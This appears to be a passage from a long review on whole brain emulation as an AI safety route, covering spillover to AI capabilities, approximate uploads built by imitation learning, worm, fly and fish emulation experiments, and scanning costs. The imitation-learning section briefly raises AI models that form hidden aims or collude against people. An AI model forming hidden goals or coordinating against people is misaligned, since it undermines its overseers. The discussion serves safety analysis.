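The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Risk reduction if the programme succeeds (b) | Added risk if it fails (c) | Chance of success must exceed |
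|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.1 points | 1% |
| 10 points | 1 point | 9% |
| 10 points | 5 points | 33% |
| 2 points | 1 point | 33% |

One way to estimate c is from how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive because of the failed programme. If the programme brings it forward by six months, and an extra year of safety work would lower the risk by 2 points, c is 1 point. The benefit b has to account for the danger of the later transition from uploads to superhuman AI, so it could be small or even negative.

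The formula treats all failures alike, but a programme that collapses early probably does no harm. Suppose there is a 60% chance of early collapse, a 30% chance of a late failure that raises the risk by 3 points, and a 10% chance of a success that lowers it by 10. On average the programme lowers the risk by 0.1 points. If late failure is instead 40% likely and early collapse 50%, the programme raises the risk by 0.2 points. The important comparison is therefore between success and late failure, and the critic thinks late failure is much more likely.

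A donor faces a stricter test, because a single grant changes the chance of success only slightly. If a grant raises that chance from 5% to 6%, and success would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, the grant lowers expected risk by only 0.1 points, which even a little spillover could cancel.

If rapid progress in designed AI produces superhuman AI in five or ten years, most results from emulation research will come too late to speed it up, which makes c small. But uploads will probably also come too late to help, which makes p small. Short timelines therefore weaken the claim that emulation research is dangerous, but they don't make the research worthwhile.

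### Scanning brains before modelling neurons

Supporters of emulation can try to reduce c by choosing which work to do first. An upload needs both detailed scans and good models of neurons, but the models may be more useful to AI developers. The brain's wiring evolved to suit its own kind of neuron, so a wiring diagram might be of little use to developers whose artificial neurons behave differently. On this view, funders should pay for scanning first and leave neuron models until later.

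Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections, is good from the standpoint of AI risk. The critic of emulation research is open to such mapping if it doesn't aim to uncover the brain's learning algorithm. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio hopes that brain maps will reveal the circuits that encode social instincts and control what the brain learns. AI developers might be able to build something similar into their systems. Payne expects useful results within about a decade, as laboratories move on to mapping whole mouse brains.

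A scan of dead tissue contains no recordings of activity, so it gives AI developers less to imitate than a living brain would. But the commenter who described brain imitation learning thought that patterns of connection would also be valuable training data. A complete map would show the cortex as well as the social circuits, and its makers could not control which part other people studied. Postponing the neuron models could also lead to the sudden arrival of uploads that Eckersley and Sandberg warn about, because computers would keep improving in the meantime.

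### Eth's case for tiny probes

Eth's solution is to speed up the development of nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices placed inside the brain, which uploads need more than brain-inspired AI does. He, Foust and Whale had earlier named the feasibility of these probes as a main uncertainty about emulation. Eth thinks uploading is unlikely to work without them because so much of the brain's processing happens inside and between individual cells. Neurons use about 10 common chemical messengers and some 200 less common ones, can affect their neighbours through electric fields, and perform computation within their branches. Existing instruments miss this activity, lack the resolution to measure it, or cover too few cells.

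Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that scans of dead tissue, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, would be enough. Eth is very doubtful, partly because a neuron in a dish may behave differently from one in a brain. Someone building brain-inspired AI could ignore most of these details or invent substitutes for them.

Eth concedes that the probes would also help brain-inspired AI catch up with designed AI, but he argues that uploads and brain-inspired AI would probably arrive closer to each other than either would to designed AI, so a similar speed-up is more likely to change which of those two comes first. Suppose that brain-inspired AI would otherwise arrive in 2040, uploads in 2042 and designed AI in 2050. If the probes bring brain-inspired AI forward by three years, to 2037, and uploads by six, to 2036, uploads will come first. But if designed AI would arrive in 2030, it will come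 first with or without the probes. These dates are invented, but the second schedule looks closer to the situation in 2026.

The probes would also produce detailed recordings of large living circuits, the very data a developer would want for brain imitation learning. Eth argues that it is still easier to speed up a neglected safeguard than to slow a popular technology, since calls for a slowdown could provoke a backlash or leave the field to less cautious people. That rule is sensible in general, but I doubt the probes count as a safeguard.

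### How much has AI needed neuroscience?

The best evidence that spillover would be small is that AI advanced greatly up to 2026 with little help from new discoveries about the brain. Most of the progress came from larger networks, more data, more computing power and better training methods. Recently, brain researchers have often borrowed ideas from AI. At the Foresight workshop, for example, Mineault and Aurelia Song of the brain-preservation company Nectome both proposed modelling brains with foundation models, large AI models trained on broad collections of data.

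Older borrowings were more important. Neural networks got their name and basic idea from the brain, and research on how animals learn from rewards influenced reinforcement learning. So even a rare contribution from neuroscience could matter a great deal. The critic agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to have much worth taking. If that is right, we can't infer much from the past about what would happen once researchers were close to an upload.

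According to *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, machine learning has in effect built an artificial cortex but has made little progress on an artificial subcortex, which AI probably doesn't need for most intellectual work. The subcortex, the deeper regions of the brain, helps produce drives and emotions, so mapping it might help safety researchers more than companies trying to build more capable AI.

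Long-term learning is more worrying. The critic thinks the slow chemical and structural changes behind it are among the most dangerous things to discover about the brain. A project could avoid revealing them by emulating only fast electrical signals, but it would give up much of the benefit. The emulation would be as unable to learn as the uploads davidad described, and the critic thinks it would be about as useful as existing language models.

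### How to train an approximate upload

If a full upload isn't possible, a rough copy of a trustworthy person might still help with safety research. The simplest method is to give a language model a very long prompt containing someone's diaries, messages and life history. A group of volunteers who call this "sideloading" describe their results as surprisingly good for the resources they had, though this is their impression, not a measurement.

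A more ambitious method is imitation learning, in which researchers record what a person does in many situations and train a model to predict her next action. One online proposal treats alignment as a gradual form of uploading and would use this method to build an AI that shares a particular person's aims. Its author thinks it may be impossible in practice to build an AI that is smarter than a person and shares her aims unless it contains some kind of emulation of her.

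The proposal tries to address a problem with prediction. Someone can imitate a chess player by making one plausible move, but predicting her requires judging how likely she is to make each possible move, which can be much harder. A model that predicts a person very well might therefore need to be smarter than that person, and it might contain a planning process with aims of its own.

Brain recordings could make the prediction easier. If they almost determine what the person will do next, predicting her is no harder than simulating her, and the model has less need for superhuman intelligence. But if the recordings are too recent, the model can read off a decision she has already made. The trainers would therefore increase the recordings' age during training, which might go from a fraction of a second to several minutes, so that the model had to work out how she got from one mental state to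 the next.

The author would train the model from scratch, because a large language model might already be more capable than the person before it learned to imitate her. The training environment would also need careful design, because a model that had to predict the weather or other people in addition to its subject could become a powerful general predictor that only seems human. The author considers this the biggest obstacle and isn't sure how hard it would be to overcome.

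Training from scratch requires a lot of data about one person. Someone who wore a brain recorder for ten hours a day would produce 3,650 hours of recordings in a year, less than 0.4% of the million hours in Mineault's estimate. A model of one person might need less data than a general model of the brain, especially with very detailed recordings. If it didn't, the trainers would have to add data from other people or start with an existing model, and the result would be less certain to share the subject's motives.

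Even a copy that stayed accurate only briefly might be useful. The author suggests running one 20 seconds ahead of the person it copies, to warn her before she takes a step in her reasoning that she would soon regret. A copy that stayed accurate for longer could do alignment research at perhaps a hundred times human speed.

### Early work on animals and social behaviour

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds early-stage technology, brought together more than 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders in Berkeley in May 2024 to discuss how neurotechnology could make AI safer. Rao describes four approaches: detailed emulation, "lo-fi" emulation from partial data, brain-computer interfaces, and AI designed to have prosocial traits. Supporters of lo-fi emulation hoped it would be faster and cheaper than a full scan.

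Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned to test the lo-fi approach by recording rodents' brain activity and behaviour as they moved around an open area, then using the methods behind language models to predict both. A Foresight grant supported his work on a kind of Turing test for copied animals, based on precise models of their behaviour. Rodents are a sensible place to start because researchers can compare the model with a living animal under controlled conditions. But success would show only that a model could predict a rodent's movements and neural activity, which is far from showing that it shared a person's values.

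Other participants wanted to borrow human traits without copying anyone. Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio described neural networks that learn to model themselves, an idea inspired by a theory that people use the same mental processes to keep track of their own attention and other people's. His team hopes this will make networks simpler and more cooperative. Even if it does, AI agents that cooperate with each other won't necessarily be considerate towards people, and could work together against them.

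### Where imitation could break down

Experts disagree about whether imitation learning is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and reply to six arguments that such imitators might. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine within the imitator. But according to the uploading proposal, imitation with very large neural networks is likely to be unsafe unless researchers solve the problem of hidden aims.

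An imitator may also fail in unfamiliar situations, as davidad warned. A model of a kind scientist might be trained on thousands of hours of data about her daily life but none about how she would behave if she had a thousand copies of herself or controlled a government. More brain recordings from her ordinary life wouldn't necessarily help.

Small errors can grow over a long run. Suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step, and that an error leads it into situations its training didn't cover, from which it never recovers. In a run of 100 steps, it spends an average of about half a step off course. In a run of 1,000 steps, the average is about 48 steps, nearly a hundred times as many for a run ten times as long. At one step per second, the model would have a 94% chance of making such an error during an eight-hour working day.

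Real imitators can recover from some mistakes, and their operators could ask the original person for corrections. But a model running a hundred times faster than that person would wait more than four subjective days for an answer that took her an hour. Frequent corrections would use up the time the speed-up was supposed to save.

The hardest disagreement is about learning. A sceptic of the proposal points out that a researcher improves over years, while a model trained only to imitate her past behaviour does not learn in the same open-ended way. Engineers could add a separate learning system, but the model would then no longer be a pure imitator, so arguments that pure imitation is safe would not apply to it.

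The author replies that a better algorithm could imitate how the person learns as well as what she does. The sceptic doubts this, because running a learning process may be the only practical way to find out where it leads after millions of steps. If so, an approximate upload would need a learning process very close to the human one, which would bring back much of the difficulty and danger of full emulation. Until someone settles this question, approximate uploads look more promising for short, closely supervised tasks than for centuries of independent research.

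Approximate uploads would also have to compete with AI that isn't limited to imitating a human. The author accepts that imitation would probably make poorer use of extra computing power than training a huge model and then rewarding it for success, and that the gap might widen as the systems grew. If governments paused the more dangerous forms of AI, approximate uploads could work on alignment without having to keep up with them. Without a pause, the uploads would need to improve themselves fast enough to compete while keeping their original values, which the author considers very hard.

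## Experiments: what has been emulated so far

Most serious attempts to emulate a brain, rather than just imitate behaviour, have used small animals. The safety argument needs a faithful copy of a trustworthy human, which is a long way off if nobody can yet copy what one worm has learned.

### The roundworm

In 1986, John White and colleagues published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The work took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let electric current pass directly from one cell to another. White's team combined images from five worms, including a larva and a male, so the map doesn't describe any single animal.

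Simulating the worm turned out to be much harder than mapping it. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes a 2004 model from Hiroshima University that responded to a virtual poke on the head. Its makers knew which neurons were connected but not the electrical properties of the connections, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. Many other sets of values could probably have produced the same response, so it is weak evidence that the model worked like a worm.

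Two more ambitious projects began around 2011. OpenWorm, a loose group of academics, set out to build a complete open-source model of the animal. Davidad, then at MIT, started Nemaload, which was going to use light to activate neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the other neurons responded. He gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. He left the project in 2012.

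A 2021 online review, *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, found no significant progress from either project. The main technical obstacle was that a connectome shows which neurons are connected, but not how strong the connections are or how much input each neuron needs before it responds. Worms learn by changing their connection strengths, and nobody knew how to measure these in a living worm. Modellers therefore modelled a generic worm with fixed strengths, so their models could not learn and did not copy any individual.

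Lack of money was another obstacle. In the comments on that review, davidad says that Nemaload needed about $1 million and had raised on the order of $100,000. He thinks hardly anyone worked towards uploading a worm from 2014 to 2017, partly because academia rewards discoveries within one field more than building machines that require advances in several. The lack of results is therefore weaker evidence of intractability than it seems, though it is a better reason to be suspicious of enthusiasts' forecasts.

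Researchers have collected much better data since then. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 study that recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms. Another team did a large part of what davidad had proposed by activating neurons with light and measuring how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from what researchers would predict from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with.

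BAAIWorm (2024) is probably the most complete recent model. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles cross a cell's membrane. The neurons control a virtual body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the worm senses. BAAIWorm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its makers compared five of the model neurons with electrical recordings from real ones, but they adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity looked right. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) cautions that the model covers one kind of behaviour and fewer than half of the neurons, so it isn't a digital twin of the worm's whole nervous system.

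Other researchers train models to predict recorded activity without simulating the underlying biology. One team used recordings from 284 worms, and its predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts a worm's movements from neural recordings withheld during training. However, each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the model assumes that neurons are independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. This assumption is sensible for predicting movement, but it leaves out the interactions between neurons that an emulation has to reproduce.

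### The fruit fly

In October 2024 a collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total, which decays over time, reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other. The signalling chemical the first neuron releases, which software predicts from the microscope images, determines whether it excites or inhibits the second.

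When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, as it would in a living fly. The model also predicted which neurons drive grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of its predictions. Nobody had tuned the model to produce these behaviours, so the test was fair, but it only covered which neurons would respond to a given signal. The Asterisk essay, whose author works on simulating worms, argues that the model isn't really a simulation of a fly's brain, because it can't learn or reproduce how the whole brain works. The essay adds that Shiu himself calls the model extremely simplified.

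*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far of what wiring can do by itself. The team built a network of 172,433 neurons from a newer connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They kept Shiu's settings and did not train anything. They then tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, with the criteria for a pass written down beforehand. As a control, they shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners.

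Seven of the 15 pathways passed and stopped working when the wiring was random. For example, sugar activated a feeding neuron and bitter tastes suppressed it. Four pathways failed, and the other four worked only in part or under special conditions. Two of the passes were less impressive than they look. Activating a steering neuron on one side met the criterion because it increased the signal to the legs on that side. But in the simulated body, a stronger signal on one side turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

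The team also put the network in a virtual body and had 20 simulated flies search nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources, many behind walls.

| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 95% |
| Shuffled wiring | 18% |
| Original wiring with the mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours, disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Original fly's leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

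The networks in the first two rows have the same neurons with the same numbers of connections, so the difference in their results shows that the fly's success depends on which neurons connect to which. The researchers still had to write the rules that turned odours into neural activity and neural activity into steps. They used existing knowledge of which neurons steer a fly, and their rule for the legs produced only forward steps, so the experiment couldn't show whether the network's command for walking backwards worked.

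### Eon Systems' virtual fly

The start-up Eon Systems attracted much more attention in March 2026 with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* includes the announcement, which attributes these behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a complete brain emulation to a body.

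Soon afterwards, Eon Systems published a more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes the project as a combination of existing brain and body models, and lets readers tell which parts came from the connectome and which parts people added.

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring of the brain | The 2024 connectome, by way of Shiu's model |
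| Links from the senses to the brain | Earlier experiments on flies, with signal strengths chosen by hand |
| Links from the brain to the body | A few output neurons with known roles, with their effects chosen by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | A separate model based on wiring and training, which barely affects behaviour |
| Body | A published model based on an X-ray scan of a fly |

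When the virtual fly turns, for example, the brain model activates a steering neuron. A formula chosen by hand converts that activity into a command to turn, and a trained controller works out how to move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. But the "engine" here includes much of the fly's nervous system. In a real fly, over 1,000 neurons work in groups to carry commands down from the brain, but Eon uses only a handful of them. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map suggests that local circuits throughout the body share control of behaviour, and Eon replaced most of those circuits with software.

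Shiu's model had already reproduced the neural activity behind feeding and grooming before Eon gave it a body. The announcement's claim of 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour refers to this earlier work, not to the virtual fly. Eon closed the loop, so that every 15 milliseconds the brain model affects the body and the body's new position affects the senses. This is useful engineering but weak evidence that the brain model is accurate, because a controller that already walks like a fly will look lifelike even if the steering signals it receives are crude. Eon's account doesn't report a comparison with shuffled wiring like the one Minnick's team made, so the video alone can't show how much the real wiring matters.

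Eon, whose team includes Shiu, says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour, and that learning, hunger and hormonal changes are largely missing from its model. Readers in an online discussion, *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, concluded from Eon's account that the fly is not a whole-brain emulation. It isn't an upload of an individual either, since the wiring came from one fly and the body from another, and nobody tested whether the simulated fly remembered anything either had learned.

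### Zebrafish and mice

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can record activity across most of its brain using proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. By 2013 one team could record about 80,000 neurons at once. A more recent dataset, ZAPBench, contains two hours of activity from over 70,000 neurons in a single fish as it responded to moving patterns and changes in light. Both recordings captured about one image a second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons.

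One team used the ZAPBench recordings to train a model that predicts a fish's brain activity from its recent activity. The researchers trained it on eight kinds of visual task and tested it on a ninth. It predicted the next image in the recording fairly well but was less accurate further ahead, and training it first on recordings from two other fish did not help. The model does not include the fish's wiring, senses or body, so even a perfect version would be a simulation, not an emulation.

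Another group started from the wiring. It mapped about 3,000 neurons in 2.4% of one fish's brain and built a very simple model of how the fish holds its eyes in position. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish, which suggests that wiring can reveal function. But the test compared one fish's wiring with the average activity of others, so it couldn't detect what made that fish different.

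The ZAPBench fish offers a better opportunity because the ZAPBench team is also mapping its connectome. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map in about a year. Researchers could then build a model from the fish's wiring and compare the model's activity with the activity recorded from the same fish.

Nobody is close to emulating a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. This is about 0.2% of the brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons for errors. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls the map a functional wiring diagram, meaning that it links the neurons' structure to recordings of their activity. The Asimov Press essay mentions a model of about 50,000 neurons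 from a column of mouse visual cortex. Researchers can check whether a model like this responds correctly to images, but it has no behaviour to compare with that of a living mouse.

Current microscopes also can't record every neuron in a living mouse or human brain, because light penetrates only about three quarters of a millimetre into brain tissue. Better scanners for dead tissue won't solve this. The Asterisk essay and Zanichelli and colleagues therefore both recommend using small animals to learn the rules by which structure determines activity, then applying those rules to larger brains where only the structure is available. The plan depends on the same rules holding in both. This is uncertain for the worm, since many of its neurons use graded signals instead of the sharp electrical spikes common in mammals.

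### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Davidad compares a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the components erased and only the wires left. But in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Cornelia Bargmann, who has studied the worm for decades, says the connectome helped researchers learn much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours. Minnick's results support both views, since the wiring was enough to find food but not to make every pathway work.

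One of the failures involved the fly's escape jump. A large neuron called the giant fibre normally triggers the jump through gap junctions. The connectome did not include these and showed only 13 chemical synapses between the giant fibre and the motor neurons for the jump, too few to make those neurons fire. When the researchers added an artificial electrical connection, the pathway worked.

The same model also responded unrealistically to smells. An odour activated 68% of the cells that represent smells in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and the cells stayed active after the odour had gone. The team got a realistic response only after reducing the strength of one class of connections to 15% of its original value. The prediction software had also classified a neuron that inhibits those cells as one that excites them. Researchers could spot these mistakes because biologists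 already knew how a fly's brain responds to odours. Someone building the first emulation of a human brain would have much less to check it against.

Davidad argues that a scan can ignore most of what is inside a cell but needs to capture what the cell's membranes and synapses do. People can react in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can travel only about the width of the gap at a synapse. Everything else that matters to fast thinking must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes.

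The shape of the membranes may not be enough to emulate a brain, because proteins embedded in them convert chemical signals into electrical ones and control how a neuron fires. Davidad expects at least dozens of kinds of these proteins to behave differently enough to matter, so a scan would have to measure how much of each kind is present across every neuron's membrane. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he estimates a chance of about 70% that this requirement will block his uploading plan.

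The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the task could be easier if the brain contains only a few hundred types of neuron and all neurons of one type behave alike. Software could then identify each neuron's type from its shape and fill in the missing properties. Davidad doubts this because he thinks the brain stores memories largely in the relative amounts of receptor proteins at individual synapses, so two neurons of the same type could hold different memories. He accepts that a synapse's size might be a good enough guide to its strength, which would make scanning far simpler.

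If it isn't, researchers will need a way to label many proteins in the same piece of tissue. They could apply one set of fluorescent tags, wash it out and apply another, as long as the tissue survived repeated washing. They could also join several dyes into a single tag, so each protein had its own combination of colours. Davidad isn't sure the chemistry for the second method would work. X-ray scanning would be faster, but it can distinguish very few kinds of tag.

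Glial cells, the brain's cells other than neurons, may matter too, because they can affect how quickly nerve fibres carry signals and how strongly synapses respond. Davidad thinks there is about a 30% chance that they will be a blocker. He says they lie in the same tissue as the neurons and probably do any computing with their own membrane proteins, so a scan that captured those proteins might solve both problems. These percentages are informal guesses about obstacles that could occur together, so they don't add up to an overall chance of failure. Another participant in the discussion thinks the greater difficulty with glia is how little research there is on them.

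Davidad's argument about speed applies only to fast thinking. Hunger, mood and attention can change over minutes or hours, which gives chemicals time to spread much further. The worm alone has over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that neurons release, and researchers have matched them with receptors in 461 pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them. This omission could be especially serious in a human upload, which might reason correctly for several seconds but lack the slower processes behind the moods and attachments that are part of why we trust a person.

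Learning raises a similar problem, because an emulation needs both the strengths of connections at the time of the scan and the rules by which they change. If those rules were wrong, the upload would gradually diverge from the original. No existing model has all the components that Asimov Press lists as essential to an emulation, which include learning, the wiring, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and chemical influences such as hormones.

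Nobody knows which of these details an emulation could safely omit. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes to find out by mapping the worm's molecules as well as its neurons and wiring, then building a model from the bottom up. Researchers could remove one kind of detail at a time from such a model and see when it stopped behaving like a worm. If the method succeeded in the worm, the plan is to extend it to zebrafish, mice and eventually humans.

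### Testing the method on organoids

Davidad suggests practising on brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. An organoid can be thin enough to see through, so a team could record its neurons' activity. The team would then slice and scan it, build a model using only the scan, and check whether the model reproduced the recorded activity. If it didn't, they could improve the scan or the model and try again with a new organoid.

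Uploading a brain organoid would test the whole process of scanning and simulation on human neurons without scanning a person. Davidad thinks the technology already exists and that laboratories could run many such tests quickly. When he discussed the idea in 2023, he knew of nobody trying it, because scientists saw organoids as stand-ins for brains rather than as things to emulate.

An organoid has no senses, body or task, so researchers could compare only patterns of activity. Some patterns, such as rhythms, are poor evidence because almost any neural circuit with feedback will produce them. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, who also took part in the discussion, warns that important processes may appear only in a whole brain. Researchers could also keep adjusting a model with enough adjustable values until it matched the data for the wrong reasons. They could guard against this by fixing their method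 in advance and testing it on organoids they had not used before.

### What would count as success?

The field has no standard test of whether an emulation works. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they are strong on connectivity but that their makers have done little to check the simulations' behaviour. A model that reproduces behaviour its makers already knew about may show only that they tuned it well.

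The Asterisk essay proposes a stricter standard. A simulated worm on a simulated laboratory plate should do what a real worm does from the same starting point. It should respond the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and its errors should not build up over time. To make this a test of prediction, the modellers would have to finish the model before seeing the real worm's response. Minnick's team came close to this standard by setting its criteria in advance, but it used behaviours that biologists had already described.

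A model could pass that test and still be a copy of a typical worm. Jeff Kaufman, who reviewed the field in 2011 and 2014, proposed a test of whether a scan has captured an individual. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and another group to respond in the opposite way, then scan and emulate each worm. If the emulations responded as their originals had learned to, the memory would have survived. Kaufman would also want the emulated worms to be able to learn something new.

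The people who built the emulations should not know how each worm had been trained. If a coin toss decided which of the two kinds of training each of ten worms received, the chance of getting all ten right by luck would be about 1 in 1,000. The builders would also have to produce the response by running the emulation. Software that predicted a worm's training directly from a scan would show that the scan contained some trace of the memory. That would be valuable to know, but it would not show that anyone could make the memory work again.

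Even in a worm, researchers would find it hard to distinguish the effects of training from other differences, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

As far as published work shows, nobody has passed this test with any animal. Minnick's virtual fly learned to avoid an odour it had previously approached, after the researchers added a rule that weakened certain synapses. But this memory formed inside the simulation and had never existed in a living fly.

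## Engineering estimates: scanning and running human brains

The fruit fly has the largest brain anyone has fully mapped, with about 140,000 neurons. A mouse has about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. Nobody has designed a complete scanning operation for a human brain, so most cost estimates start with the mouse and scale up.

### The falling price of a mouse brain

*Scaling up connectomics* (2023), from the British medical charity Wellcome, proposes a full map of a mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. According to Asimov Press, Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and that proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons, would cost another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years and produce about 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) of data. The whole project could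 take 17 years.

Proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, or an average of roughly three hours per neuron. The hardest cells take far longer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting the local branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours.

In January 2026, Schons wrote in Asimov Press that recent advances had opened a path to mapping the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He credited expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and a tracing program called PATHFINDER.

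Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its thinnest nerve fibres. These fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide, and a light microscope can't separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres. Technicians form a gel throughout a thin slice of brain and add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the tissue apart evenly. After a twentyfold expansion in each direction, a 50-nanometre fibre is a micrometre wide and easy to see. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) says this method can match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. Fluorescent dyes can also mark particular proteins in the expanded tissue, whereas electron microscopes produce only grey images.

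Protein barcodes deal with tracing errors, which are hard to avoid because nerve fibres are so long. At 20 nanometres per image, a fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. Software that made only one error per 100,000 images would still mistrace about 39% of such fibres. E11 Bio, the nonprofit where Payne works, gives neurons genes for a set of protein tags, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. With 18 tags there are 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. Coloured antibodies reveal a neuron's combination along its whole length, so software can match two pieces of the same neuron even if the slice between them is missing.

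The main difficulty is getting the genes into every neuron. Viruses usually carry them, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite one that reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. The limited number of tag combinations is less of a problem because two neurons with the same barcode usually lie far apart. Even in a human brain, with 25 tags, only about 10 million neurons would be connected to another with the same barcode.

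PATHFINDER, from Google Research, uses better software to reduce the same errors. It generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons, and a second model, which covers a larger area, rejects shapes that no real neuron would have. A 2025 preprint reports that it makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality electron microscope images. Asimov Press gives its speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that is the output of one person using the tool, a mouse brain would still take about 3,700 person-years. At $10 an hour, the wage that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreading, this would cost about $74 million, which is most of Schons's budget.

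The $100 million figure therefore depends on nearly every step getting cheaper together. Even if proofreading were free, imaging alone would cost two or three times $100 million by Wellcome's estimate. Payne's breakdown of that estimate also includes $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons by computer. PATHFINDER's reported gain comes from electron microscope images, while the savings on imaging come from light microscopes, and nobody has yet shown both savings together on a large piece of brain. Later in the same essay, Schons more cautiously estimates "low hundreds of millions" for the first mouse map and tens of millions for each one after that. Payne also predicts a hundredfold fall in cost within five years, though his organisation is developing the technology.

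### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,400 times the volume. The costs of slicing, staining, microscope time and storage grow in proportion to the volume of tissue, unless the equipment improves. Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one, which is cheaper because the microscopes are already paid for.

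Human proofreading cannot grow in proportion to the number of neurons, so mapping a whole human brain is possible only if software corrects almost all of its own mistakes. Proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000 today. At that price, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. Even at PATHFINDER's reported speed, checking a human brain would take about nine million person-years. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be about one cent.

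Storing the data is a more manageable problem. At 10 nanometres per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), a scan of a human brain would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes at one byte per voxel. At two bytes, it would fill twice that, or up to about a sixth of the 16 zettabytes of digital storage that Zanichelli and colleagues cite for the whole world in 2025. However, existing software can compress brain images 128-fold without harming neuron tracing, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes. Images in 30 colours would need 30 times as much. It is unclear whether heavy compression would preserve the faint differences between synapses that an upload might depend on.

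Schons guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars, less than his estimate for the first human connectome alone. These figures are consistent only if scanning gets much cheaper between the first connectome and the first emulation, and he says that either his cost or his timing estimates could be far off. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so his estimate doesn't cover copying a known person, which the safety argument depends on.

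### Electrons, visible light or X-rays

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* gives the most explicit cost calculation for scanning a particular person's brain. Davidad assumes 1,400 cubic centimetres of tissue, expanded elevenfold in each direction to about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer of a sample at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second. Finishing within ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each, before research, staff or buildings.

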